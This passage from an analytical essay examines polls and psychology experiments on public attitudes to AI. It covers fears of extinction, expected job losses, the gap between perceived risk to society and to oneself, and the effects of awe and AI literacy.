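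Journalists sometimes blur the wording further. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Politico wrote that 63 per cent of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Those respondents had said that the risk was at least moderate. People who called it very small presumably also thought that AI could destroy humanity. Landymore's (2026) headline, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, went further, although only 37 per cent thought the risk significant or destruction almost certain.

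Rethink's low figures may understate worry about extinction, because its sample may have been unusually fond of technology. Its respondents came from Prolific, a website where people volunteer for online studies, and it estimated that 48 per cent of the public expected more good than harm from AI. Monmouth had found 9 per cent. The sample, or Rethink's longer list of answers, is a more likely explanation for the gap than the one Rethink suggests, which is that Monmouth's mention of computers thinking for themselves may have frightened people. Gallup's question didn't mention this, and Gallup got 10 per cent that spring.

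People consistently rank AI below older threats. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and AI came fifth of nine possible causes. When Rethink asked for the single most likely cause, 42 per cent chose nuclear war and 4 per cent chose AI. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let people choose up to three causes, and nuclear war was still the most common choice, at 55 per cent.

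In YouGov's poll, 63 per cent of frequent users of AI tools were concerned about human extinction from AI, compared with 37 per cent of people who never used them. Age probably explains part of this difference, since adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned. At the end of 2024, 49 per cent of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, a higher share than among the public as a whole. Monmouth found no such difference between people who had heard a lot about AI and people who had heard little. The claim that familiarity makes people complacent therefore looks clearly wrong, but it is less clear that familiarity makes them more concerned.

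Donald Trump's voters used to be more worried about AI than Democratic voters, but are now less worried. In May 2023, 70 per cent of Trump's voters and 60 per cent of Joe Biden's thought AI threatened humanity. In Politico's 2026 poll, 60 per cent of Trump's voters and 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's saw at least a moderate risk. The questions differed, but that would not obviously push the two groups in opposite directions. Trump had by then called the warnings a hoax, so some of his supporters may have adopted his view.

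### Answers made up on the spot

Most people have probably thought little about extinction from AI before a pollster mentions it. Some of their answers may be what Rethink calls "pseudo-opinions", which people make up during the interview and forget afterwards.

YouGov found some evidence for this in 2023. It first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming any causes, and 43 per cent were concerned. It then asked about specific causes, and 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race and 46 per cent about AI doing so. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity also fears that humanity will end, so the first figure should be at least as high as the others. Naming a cause evidently created some concern that people hadn't expressed minutes earlier.

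The Yahoo poll of October 2025 has a similar problem. In it, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. At least 24 per cent must have given both answers. These views are not strictly contradictory, as a machine could escape control without being more intelligent than humans, but it is doubtful that all of these respondents had this distinction in mind. Many probably agreed with each statement because it sounded plausible.

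Two YouGov polls are also evidence that people don't simply say whatever the previous question suggests. The first, in April 2023, asked 20,810 adults about extinction after mentioning fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics complained that this had primed people, so YouGov asked 1,000 citizens without the preamble and let them answer that extinction by AI was impossible. In both polls, 46 per cent were concerned.

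In the second poll, YouGov also randomly assigned people to one of three questions about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development. Support was 57 per cent when the question included no arguments, 61 per cent when it quoted only the open letter's warning, and 60 per cent when it also included the critics' reply. With about 330 people in each group, differences below roughly 7 points could be due to chance, so the experiment rules out only large effects. In the first poll, the question that quoted only the warning had drawn 69 per cent support. YouGov notes that it ran that poll shortly after the letter came out, and the timing may have mattered more than the wording.

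Stable poll results don't show that individuals hold steady views. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, each poll would still find about 50 per cent support. To rule this out, researchers have to ask the same people again.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interviewed 1,241 Americans in February or March 2026 and again in June or July, and both times asked whether AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years would be positive or negative. The correlation between people's two answers was 0.64. For a factual question, how often they had used AI in the past month, it was 0.66. People's expectations of AI were therefore about as stable as their accounts of their own behaviour, although the calculation left out about 150 people, probably those who were unsure at least once.

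Annenberg did not ask about extinction, and opinions about it may well be less stable, because people have less experience to draw on. But people's answers about extinction fit with their other views. Rethink found that people who gave a higher probability of extinction within fifty years also worried more about AI and were more likely to support a pause, a pattern that random answers would not produce.

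Answers about extinction are better evidence of a general unease about AI than of how likely people think extinction is, and the exact percentages aren't very reliable. In The Argument's poll, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI among their two most important issues. That would be strange if they expected AI to kill them soon, but less strange if they were expressing a vague unease or thinking of the distant future.

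Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press in an interview about its poll that he worried mainly about jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down I-35 day and night. On machines turning against people, he mentioned the film *Terminator* and said, "I don't know where it's going to land."

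## Surveys about jobs, for society and for oneself

Most Americans agree with Theusch that AI threatens jobs. In June 2026, 71 per cent told Pew Research Center that it would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in August 2024. The rise is almost three times the margin of error for the difference. Only 5 per cent expected more jobs, the same as in 2024, while the share expecting little difference fell from 14 to 10 per cent. The rise was largest among adults under 30, from 61 to 73 per cent, which brought them level with middle-aged people. Among those aged 65 and over, most of whom do not work, 63 per cent expected fewer jobs.

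Other pollsters get similar results. The table adds a Quinnipiac University poll, from Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (2026); the Bentley–Gallup survey, from Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*; and polls by CBS News (2026) and Fox News, the latter from its *How do voters feel about AI?*.

| Poll | What people judged | Fewer jobs (%) | More jobs (%) |
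|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, November 2025 | Jobs lost against jobs created, next five years | 58 | 10 |
| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Job opportunities | 70 | 7 |
| Bentley–Gallup, 2026 | Number of US jobs, next decade | nearly 80 | 6 |
| CBS News, May 2026 | Number of US jobs, no period given | 65 | 18 |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Number of US jobs, next 20 years | 71 | 5 |

Fox's figure for losses is the lowest, partly because 31 per cent said it was too soon to tell. CBS's figure for new jobs differs most from the others, perhaps because its published answers don't include "not sure". Quinnipiac's figure for losses had risen by 14 points in a year, twice as much as Pew's had risen in two years.

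People have long expected machines to destroy jobs, though. Jacobs (2026) notes in *What is Work For?* that Charlotte Brontë wrote in 1849 of textile machinery that "threw thousands out of work", and that the US secretary of labor asked in 1927 whether mechanisation simply dispensed with workers. In 1971, 71 per cent of Canadians expected computers to cause unemployment, the same figure as Pew's for AI. This belief could reflect a general suspicion of machines that people apply to each new one. The recent rise of 7 points in two years is harder to explain that way, since a long-held suspicion should stay fairly steady.

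### The public and the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of 2024 Pew surveys that put the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. Comparing their answers can help show whether the public is more dazzled by AI than the people who build it are.

| View of AI, mostly over the next 20 years | Public (%) | AI experts (%) |
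|---|---|---|
| It will lead to fewer US jobs | 64 | 39 |
| It will lead to more US jobs | 5 | 19 |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 56 | 25 |
| Positive effect on how people do their jobs | 23 | 73 |
| Positive effect on the economy | 21 | 69 |
| Extremely or very likely to make people more productive | 17 | 74 |
| More likely to benefit than harm them personally | 24 | 76 |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 11 | 47 |

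Strong admiration combined with little worry about ordinary people's work is a much better description of the experts than of the public.

The experts may also be wrong. They know what the machines can do, but the number of jobs also depends on what customers buy with the money they save, how fast companies reorganise, and whether new kinds of work appear. Those are questions for labour economists, and Pew drew its experts from people who had written papers for, or presented at, 21 AI conferences. Most of them also expected to gain from the technology. Pew did not weight their answers, because nobody knows the make-up of the whole profession. A different mix of men and women would have changed the overall result, since 63 per cent of the men but only 36 per cent of the women expected AI to be good for the country.

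The experts were more pessimistic than the public about some occupations. Sixty-two per cent of them expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33 per cent of the public, and 38 per cent expected fewer for lawyers, compared with 23 per cent. The two groups agreed almost exactly about cashiers (73 per cent of each expected fewer jobs) and journalists (about 60 per cent). The public was more pessimistic about teachers, by 43 per cent to 31. Theusch is closer to the experts on this than to most of the public. One expert, who thought that truck drivers would be gone in 10 or 20 years, asked the interviewer, "What are they going to do?"

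Far more people expected AI to cut jobs than thought it very likely to make people more productive (17 per cent). This is puzzling, because if machines take over people's work and just as much still gets done, each remaining worker must be producing more. The 17 per cent leaves out anyone who thought higher productivity only somewhat likely, and some may have taken the question to be about whether AI would help them with their own work. Even so, many people seem to foresee the job losses without expecting the extra wealth that would normally come with them. They are then unlikely to ask who will get that wealth, which was Brynjolfsson's worry about the "Turing trap".

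### The threat to other people's jobs

People can expect job losses in the country without expecting to lose their own job. Pew's best-known evidence for this comes from a telephone survey of 2,001 adults in the summer of 2015. *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith, 2016) reports that 65 per cent thought robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work currently done by humans within 50 years, but 80 per cent of workers thought their own job or occupation would still exist in its current form by then. *Americans believe the threat of job automation is real* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) quotes someone who called this "a real disconnect".

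The first figure covers all adults, but Smith's breakdown by employer implies that about 60 per cent of workers expected widespread automation. At least 40 per cent must therefore have expected both widespread automation and the survival of their own occupation.

The two beliefs can both be true, because machines could do much of the country's work while most occupations survive with fewer people in them. The question about survival is also a poor measure of how safe people feel, because workers can expect their occupation to last and still fear losing their own jobs. Manual workers were the most likely to say that their occupation would definitely still exist, at 41 per cent, compared with 34 per cent of professionals and 23 per cent of managers. Yet 17 per cent of manual workers were at least somewhat concerned that their employer would replace people with machines, compared with 5 per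 cent of other workers.

Only 11 per cent of workers were worried about losing their current job to a machine. More worried about losing it because of bad management (26 per cent), a shrinking industry (22) or somebody willing to do the job for less (20). These were reasonable priorities in 2015, when very few employers had a machine that could take over a whole job.

### Why a gap need not be an error

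The society-self gap can be large even when everyone's expectations are correct. Suppose AI will remove one job in five, and everyone knows whose jobs will go. All workers would expect the country to lose jobs, but only one in five would expect to lose their own, a gap of 80 points.

Now suppose that nobody knows whose jobs will go, and every worker has the same 20 per cent chance of losing theirs. A worker who has to answer yes or no should say that she expects to keep her job, because she probably will. If everyone reasons like this, the gap is 100 points. A fifth of the workers will turn out to be wrong, even though they all answered reasonably.

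A pollster could detect an error by asking for numbers. If worker *i* has a chance *pᵢ* of losing her job, the expected share of jobs lost among *N* workers is simply the average of those chances:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N = share of jobs lost.

If workers on average expect one job in five to disappear but put the chance of losing their own at 10 per cent, they cannot all be right. Psychologists call this kind of mistake unrealistic optimism. None of the pollsters above asked for both numbers, so their results can't show whether people are making this mistake.

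The example also leaves out the harm to people who keep their jobs. If a fifth of workers lost their jobs, many would apply for the jobs that remained, and employers could offer lower wages, as Wiener warned. Someone who correctly believes her job is safe could therefore still end up worse off.

### How large the gap is

When pollsters ask about harm in general, the gap between perceived harm to society and to oneself is small. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57 per cent of Americans said AI was bad for society and 49 per cent said it was bad for them personally, a gap of 8 points. In February, Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) found a gap of 9 points, with 40 per cent expecting a negative impact on society over 20 years and 31 per cent expecting one on themselves.

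Few people are likely to think that AI is bad for them but good for society. If hardly anyone in ABC's poll thought this, then about six in seven of the respondents who called AI bad for society also called it bad for themselves.

Wording can even reverse the gap. In Pew's 2024 survey, 35 per cent of the public expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, but 43 per cent thought it more likely to harm than benefit them personally. A third chose "equally positive and negative" on the question about the country, while the personal question had no middle option. The ABC and Pew surveys from 2026 are better evidence because each used the same answer options for society and self.

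A University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) suggests that part of the gap between perceived risk to society and to oneself has nothing to do with how people see themselves. Of 2,519 American adults surveyed in October 2025, 48.6 per cent said AI was very or extremely risky for society, but only 34.7 per cent said the same about the average American. Respondents had no reason to flatter the average American, yet the figures still differed by 14 points. "Society" includes elections, schools and the news, and people can think those are in danger without thinking that any particular person is.

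The gap is wider for jobs. In the Fox poll of November 2025, 58 per cent of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created within five years, while about 30 per cent of employed voters were extremely or very concerned about their own jobs. The 30 per cent figure is doubtful, because even the most worried groups in Fox's breakdown reached only 26 per cent. Either way, most employed voters were not very concerned. Concern ranged from 24 per cent in sales, property and finance to 14 per cent in education, but these differences are too small to be reliable with perhaps 100 people sampled in each industry.

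The same voters were more pessimistic about the longer term. Among those in work, 39 per cent thought AI was bad for their current job, and 48 per cent thought it was bad for their long-term career.

In September 2026 CBS News found that more workers expected AI to make their job easier than expected it to make it harder, even though workers tended to expect fewer jobs overall. Some may not have considered that making work easier can reduce the number of jobs. If a program halves the time a report takes, the employer may need only half as many people to write reports. Others may have seen this connection but were thinking about the near future when they answered about their own job.

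### Perceived and estimated exposure

Better evidence of bias would be people in highly exposed occupations who think their own risk is low. To look for them, researchers need an estimate of exposure that doesn't depend on workers' beliefs. They usually divide an occupation into tasks and work out what share a machine could do.

In May and June 2022, Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner asked 3,012 workers in Germany what percentage of the core activities in their occupation machines could take over (*Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, 2023). They compared each answer with a figure from the research institute of the German employment agency, whose experts had judged task by task what 2019 technology could fully automate. Two-thirds of the workers (67.5 per cent) guessed too low, 21.4 per cent guessed too high, and the rest were within 5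 percentage points of the institute's figure.

| Occupations | Median of workers' guesses (%) | Median of experts' estimates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half automatable | 20 | 25 |
| At least half automatable | 30 | 75 |

Workers in the more exposed occupations therefore guessed too low by 45 points, and the others by only 5. The bias in question may explain some of this difference, but part of it is arithmetical. The correlation between guesses and estimates was only 0.2, so most people had little idea how exposed their occupation was. People who guess with little knowledge are more likely to guess too low when the estimate is high, and a machine cleaner, whose occupation the experts rated at 100 per cent, could not have guessed too high. If ignorance were the whole explanation, people in the less exposed occupations would mostly have guessed too high, but their typical guess was also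 slightly low. German workers as a whole seem to have underestimated what machines could do.

People who underestimate the threat to their own jobs may be underestimating machines in general. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) partly tests this by asking German tax advisers about several occupations. It found that 97.7 per cent of the advisers put the automatability of their own occupation below the employment agency's estimate, but 99.3 per cent did the same for tax clerks, the assistants whose work they know well. They also ranked the occupations correctly, with clerks as the most exposed. If they had been exempting only themselves, their guesses about clerks should have been much closer to the agency's estimate.

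The estimates could also be a poor guide to who will lose work. German administrative employees scored 100 per cent for automatability with 2019 technology, but they were still employed when surveyed three years later. Even when a machine could do a task, a person may do it more cheaply, or customers may prefer a person. Lergetporer and colleagues also cite two well-known estimates of how many American jobs were at high risk of automation. One looked at whole occupations and put the share at about 47 per cent. The other allowed for differences between jobs in the same occupation and put it at about 9 per cent. Whether a worker who thought her job was safe was being too optimistic therefore depends on which estimate is used.

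*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes studies in which researchers had ChatGPT judge which tasks generative AI could automate, and warns that a model may overrate or underrate its own abilities. Some of these studies also use an international list of occupations that doesn't weight the tasks in each job, so a duty that takes ten minutes a week can count as much as one that takes all day.

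The German workers gave their estimates before ChatGPT existed. Jacobs, a researcher at Oxford University and Google DeepMind, reports on a newer survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The polling organisation More in Common conducted it in June and July 2026 with support from DeepMind. Forty per cent of white-collar workers thought AI at least somewhat likely to replace their job within ten years, compared with 29 per cent of manual and service workers. Jacobs points out that recent estimates also find white-collar work the most exposed to AI.

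The online Indian sample could exaggerate this difference, because it was 84 per cent white-collar and Indians were especially worried about automation. Indians made up roughly 29 per cent of the white-collar respondents and 15 per cent of the others. If Indians in every kind of job were 15 points more worried than everyone else, that alone would create a difference of about 2 points. The actual difference was 11 points, so most of it must have another cause.

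By 2026, workers in these countries had a fair idea of which broad kinds of job were most exposed, but individuals may still have misjudged their own risk. If an accountant worried too much and a copywriter too little, their errors would cancel out in the white-collar average. We also can't tell from estimates of exposure whether 40 per cent was the right level of worry.

### Are Turing's intellectuals more worried?

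Turing expected intellectuals to fear for their jobs, but in both the 1971 Canadian survey and Pew's 2015 survey, manual workers worried more. Jacobs found the opposite in 2026. His question and three of his four countries were different from Pew's, so the size of the change is uncertain, but one would expect a reversal after computers became able to write and program.

Even white-collar workers who fear for their jobs have not turned against AI in the way Turing imagined intellectuals would, though not all white-collar workers are intellectuals. In the Fox poll of November 2025, voters with a college degree were more likely than other voters to call AI good for their current job (by 15 points), their career (13 points) and society (10 points). An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in February and March 2026 found that negative feelings about AI became less common as education rose.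 According to The Greek Courier (2026), a blog that reposted NBC's report, 77 per cent of professional managers had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 50 per cent of blue-collar workers.

Educated workers tend to like AI more and to fear more for their own jobs, perhaps in both cases because AI is useful in their work. Workers with less education are less likely to think that AI will replace them, but they also like it less, which is not what we would expect if admiration were blinding people to the risk. They could still be overlooking their own risk, particularly in jobs like truck driving, where experts expected many more losses than the public did.

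Some of the resistance Turing described appeared in 2015 as doubts about what machines would do. That year, 37 per cent of college graduates thought it unlikely that robots and computers would do much of people's work within 50 years, compared with 28 per cent of people who had not attended college. Turing would probably have recognised his "heads in the sand" objection in these doubts. A kinder explanation is that graduates had heard more of these forecasts and seen more of them fail.

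Poorer voters may be less aware that AI could increase inequality. In December 2025, Fox News found that 44 per cent of voters expected AI to increase income inequality over five years, while 20 per cent expected it to reduce inequality. The share expecting an increase was 49 per cent among those earning $50,000 or more and 37 per cent among those earning less. Ten months later, an ABC poll asked whether there was a high risk of greater inequality, and similar majorities at every income level said there was. Poorer voters may have caught up during 2026, or the difference may never have been large, but the two questions differ too much to tell.

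### If most work lost its market value

Nearly all these questions are about the number of jobs. Pollsters seldom ask the larger question of how people would live if a machine outperformed most of them at most work and hardly anyone would pay for what they can do. A respondent who expects "fewer jobs" could be thinking of a bad recession or of the end of paid work.

Jacobs asked workers how large a guaranteed income, as a percentage of their salary, they would need to give up their job. Most said they would leave for their full current salary, but 20 per cent said they would stay even if offered 120 per cent of it. That share varied little between low earners (21 per cent), middle earners (18 per cent) and high earners (22 per cent), or between white-collar (21 per cent) and blue-collar workers (17 per cent).

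He also sorted workers by what they valued most about having a job. Pay and benefits came first for 26 per cent, and the rest put purpose and learning, the company of others, or status first. The 26 per cent is probably too low, because about a third of those he classified had rated two or three of these equally, and his tie-breaking rule tended to favour reasons other than pay. But the balance between reasons hardly varied with income, and purpose and learning came first for 33 per cent of craft workers, compared with 38 per cent of professionals. If these answers are a fair guide, craft workers have almost as much to lose as Turing's intellectuals when a machine can do their work.

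Jacobs then asked what people would do if they could no longer do their job but still received an income. Among those who worked mainly for pay, 79 per cent said they would turn to leisure or travel. Of those who cared most about purpose, 57 per cent would volunteer or look after others. But 55 per cent of those who worked for status would start a business, find another job or do something similar, which assumes that somebody would still pay for their work.

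The question also assumes that respondents would receive the income, so they did not have to consider who would provide it, how long it would last, or what they would do if it never came. Workers who thought AI was more likely to take their job were willing to leave it for slightly less money. Jacobs warns that his data can't show why, and pessimists may simply ask for less. Workers might also accept less if they suspected that their work would soon be worth less, as Wiener had said it would.

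## Psychological experiments on admiration and perceived risk

Only about one in ten Americans tell pollsters they are mainly excited about AI. If admiration makes people overlook harm, it does so either in that minority or in ways a survey question would miss. Psychologists have studied several habits of mind that could have this effect, though often in research on attitudes toward older technologies such as nuclear power.

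### Judging risk by liking

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of something by their overall feeling about it. People who like a technology tend to think it both useful and safe, and people who dislike it tend to think the opposite. Among the activities a society allows, though, the riskier ones should if anything be more useful, because societies tend to ban dangerous activities that bring no benefit.

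*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) reports two experiments that tested the idea. In the first, 54 Australian psychology students rated the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and alcoholic drinks. About half had unlimited time. The others had roughly five seconds per item, which should have made them rely more on feeling and less on reasoning. The average correlation between students' ratings of an item's risk and benefit was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it. For alcoholic drinks, it went from 0.07 to −0.71. With fewer than 30 students in each group, the figure for any single item is rough, but 19 of the 23 moved in the predicted direction.

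In the second experiment, just over 200 students in Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and then rated them again. Each of four groups read about either the risks or the benefits, described as either high or low. Students who read about nuclear power's good safety record lowered their average rating of its risk from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10. They also raised their average rating of its benefits from 5.25 to 6.02, although they had read nothing new about benefits. Reading that the benefits were high lowered the average risk rating for all three technologies.

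This is the best experimental support for the suspicion that admiration keeps people from seeing risk. A company could make its product seem safer by talking only about how useful it is. But across 657 readings by students, the text moved the rating it was meant to move only about half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45 per cent of the time and the opposite way 23 per cent of the time, so the full effect appeared in fewer than a quarter of all readings. Finucane and colleagues also accept that some students may have reached the second rating by reasoning, for instance by supposing that an industry with few accidents is well run in other respects.

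In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022) repeated the second experiment with larger samples and again found a strong negative relationship between judged risk and judged benefit. Unlike in the original experiment, stressing that a technology had few benefits did not make it seem riskier. They also found that the relationship can depend on people's mood at the time, which is hard to explain if people are only reasoning about the technology.

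The closest test on AI is a German survey, *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,100 people each rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do in the next ten years, from "AI promotes innovation" to "AI considers humans as a threat". People who gave higher risk ratings on average tended to give lower benefit ratings (a correlation of −0.64). Statements rated riskier also tended to be rated less beneficial (−0.52).

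Both figures fit the affect heuristic, but neither shows that feeling caused the ratings. People rated AI's misuse by criminals as the riskiest of the 71 developments, but they didn't need to rely on feeling to see that it is also not very useful. The correlation across people is better evidence, but it has a similar flaw. Someone who happened to be given the statements about criminals and warfare would report high risk and little benefit whatever they felt about AI in general. A proper test would require changing people's feelings about AI, as Finucane and colleagues tried to do for nuclear power.

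Even if the heuristic applies to AI, it can raise perceived risk as well as lower it. The Germans surveyed saw considerable risk in the 71 developments and rated their benefits slightly below neutral. Judging by feeling would therefore lead a typical member of this public to exaggerate the danger.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares these Germans with 119 AI researchers, most of them also in Germany. Ratings run from −100 to 100.

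| Measure | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Average perceived benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Average overall judgment (negative to positive) | −19.7 | −4.0 |
| Correlation between risk and benefit | −0.64 | −0.30 |
| Weight of benefit compared with risk in the overall judgment | 2.0 times | 3.2 times |

The researchers' ratings of risk and benefit were less closely related than the public's, as one would expect if they knew enough to judge the two separately. But they also gave risk less weight when judging a development overall. This differs from the affect heuristic, because a person can see a risk clearly and still judge mainly by the benefits. Californians who were confident of a technology's benefits did much the same in 1972. The researchers who answered may not be typical, though, since they were about a quarter of those invited and nearly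 four in five were men.

Liking and fear can also rise together. According to *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026), earlier studies found that people trust a machine more when it seems human, but some also found that people see more risk in it. This is puzzling because people usually see less risk in things they trust. If both findings hold, a chatbot that seems human could gain people's trust and worry them at the same time.

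### Awe without understanding

People may also admire AI because they don't know how it works. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, compare it to a conjuring trick. Writing a love poem seems to require emotions. Someone who knows that a computer has learned patterns from a great deal of text can explain its poem without them. People who don't know this see the poem as magical and feel awe, the response to something too large to fit into one's understanding of the world. That awe makes them keener to use AI.

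Most people expect the reverse. Tully and colleagues asked 36 executives at a European insurance company whether they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI or less, and all 36 chose those who knew more.

The researchers measured AI literacy, meaning what people know about AI, with multiple-choice tests rather than self-ratings. In one study, 1,006 Americans matched to the population took a 25-question test and then said whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do five tasks, such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. On a seven-point scale, preference for the AI was on average 0.1 points lower for each additional correct answer, or about one point lower for ten. People with lower scores were also more likely to agree that AI seemed magical, which accounted for part of the difference in preference.

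A later study asked one group to judge tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as a sense of humour, and another to judge tasks that need only logic or calculation. People who knew less about AI were keener on it for the first kind of task, and people who knew more were keener on it for the second. Awe at machines with apparently human qualities would produce this reversal, but general gullibility about computers would not.

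The most useful study for the question of overlooked consequences measured fear as well. A thousand online participants took a 17-question test, then answered questions about awe, AI's abilities and their willingness to adopt it. They also said how much they feared that AI would make people obsolete, turn against them, or cost them their humanity or their connection with each other. The published statistics can be converted into correlations with the formula

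r = t / √(t² + df),

where t measures how clearly a relationship stands out from chance and df is roughly the number of participants.

| Attitude | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|
| Seeing AI as magical | −0.21 |
| Feeling awe at AI | −0.21 |
| Fearing AI's effect on humanity | −0.11 |
| Being willing to adopt AI | −0.07 |
| Believing AI is capable | 0.15 |

People who knew less about AI felt more awe at it and were slightly more willing to adopt it, even though they were also more afraid of it and thought it less capable.

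These attitudes are compatible because they concern different decisions. Asking a chatbot for a recipe does a person no harm and doesn't noticeably hasten the day when machines make people obsolete, so someone who dreads that day has little reason not to ask. Awe can also be uneasy, as it was for the Americans Lee interviewed about computers in 1963. When Tully and colleagues took fear and perceived ability into account, the link between low AI literacy and willingness to adopt AI became stronger. Fear was apparently deterring some of the people whom awe attracted.

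The link between AI literacy and willingness to adopt AI was weak, however. The study measured willingness with four statements from Ipsos's international survey, including one about whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. The correlation was −0.07, so literacy accounted for only half a per cent of the variation in people's answers. Awe seems to matter more when people choose between a human and an AI for a particular task than when they answer general survey questions. This may be why surveys so often find that educated people like AI more, even though people who score well on a test about AI are less awed by it.

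Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries and found more enthusiasm where AI literacy was lower, even after allowing for income, schooling and life expectancy. Their measure of a country's literacy was based partly on the number of people with AI-related job titles, so it may describe the local technology industry better than the general public.

None of these studies assigned literacy at random. People who do well on a test about AI may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure, and teaching someone how a language model works may not change what they feel about it. Tully and colleagues nonetheless warn that explaining AI to customers could make it less appealing, though based on their figures, it might also make customers less afraid.

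### Retreat to what only humans can do

When the program AlphaGo was beating the best human players of the board game Go, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin became interested in how people react to AI's successes. Santoro noticed that people discussing the news sounded defensive and soon turned to what AI still couldn't do.

Santoro and Monin tested whether news about AI changes what people think makes someone human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes their list of 20 human attributes. AI shares ten of these to some degree, such as using language, using logic and remembering things. The other ten included having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed that respondents saw only a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the rest.

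Around 800 other people then read an article, half about an AI revolution and half about the remarkable qualities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that machines lack. Santoro and Monin call this the AI effect and found it again when participants read only a brief mention that AI was improving.

The researchers had also expected readers to downgrade logic, language and the other shared attributes, but they did not. Readers put more weight on love and morality without denying that machines were good at logic. Their response therefore differs from the "heads in the sand" objection, in which people deny that a machine could think because they dread the consequences. It is closer to Jefferson's demand that a machine write a sonnet from emotions it felt.

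The AI effect could make people less aware of consequences if it reassures them. Someone who believes that the essential part of a person is safe from machines may feel that people are safe too. But employers pay for logic and language, and a bookkeeper with a good sense of humour can still lose her job if software can do the books. Monin expects employers to value interpersonal skills more as AI spreads, but the experiments didn't test this. The ratings were about human nature, so they can't show whether readers became more or less worried about jobs. A person might value human relationships more because AI seems to threaten them.

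Santoro and Monin ran these experiments shortly before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether regular users still feel threatened. People still attribute feelings only to living things. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 participants rated 26 entities and thought ChatGPT was about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. Yet they judged a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, so people can hold a machine responsible even when they think it has no inner life.

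Other experiments found more negative effects on how people see each other. According to *AI-induced dehumanization*, people attribute something like a human mind to machines with social and emotional skills, and then judge actual humans, including employees, as less human and treat them worse. The effect weakens when the machine has abilities that no human has, and people see a contrast between humans and machines instead. *Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports that treating a language model as humanlike raised people's view of their own mind but made the human mind seem less unique in other people.

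If these results hold outside the laboratory, they suggest a harm that pollsters rarely ask about. A shop assistant who works beside a charming machine could keep her job but find that customers are ruder to her than before. If customers don't notice this change in their own behavior, they are unlikely to be aware of the harm.

### Harm to other people, or later

Unrealistic optimism about one's own prospects would explain part of the society-self gap. Psychologists commonly test for it by asking people whether their own risk is above or below the average for people like them. If most people choose "below", it seems that some of them must be wrong.

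This test needs careful interpretation, because most people's risk can in fact be below average. Suppose nine workers each have a 5 per cent chance of losing their job and the tenth has a 55 per cent chance. The average is (9 × 5 + 55) / 10 = 10 per cent, and nine of the ten are below it. AI may well spread risk this unevenly, since it could replace most of the work in one occupation and little of the work in another. Researchers therefore need to compare each person's guess with an independent estimate of that person's risk, as Lergetporer and colleagues did with German workers.

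The survey by Brauner and colleagues could add to this, because respondents rated the risk of each AI development both to themselves and to society. The two sets of ratings correlated so strongly (0.93) that the researchers left out the ratings for society. A high correlation doesn't rule out optimism, though, because optimism would appear as a difference between the average ratings. If everybody rated every risk 20 points lower for themselves than for society, the correlation would still be perfect.

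*First-Person Plural (Versus Singular) Pronoun Use Is Linked to Greater Perception* (2025) connects the use of "we" instead of "I" with seeing AI as more of a threat. This is consistent with the idea that people see less danger when they think only about themselves. But "we" may also bring to mind a larger group, and more things can happen to a larger group. In that case, the difference in perceived threat would not be an error.

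People may also give harm less weight because it seems far off. Brauner and colleagues looked for this effect by asking how likely each development was within ten years. The correlation between a statement's expected likelihood and its perceived risk was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero, and they concluded that how far off a development seems doesn't affect how people judge it.

This conclusion is too strong. With only 71 statements, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to nearly 0.4. Likelihood is also a poor measure of how distant a development seems, since someone may rate it unlikely because they expect it in 2060 or because they don't expect it at all. People asked to rate the risk of a development probably imagine that it has already arrived, so they could rate it as very dangerous and still go months without thinking about it.

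### The case for paying little attention

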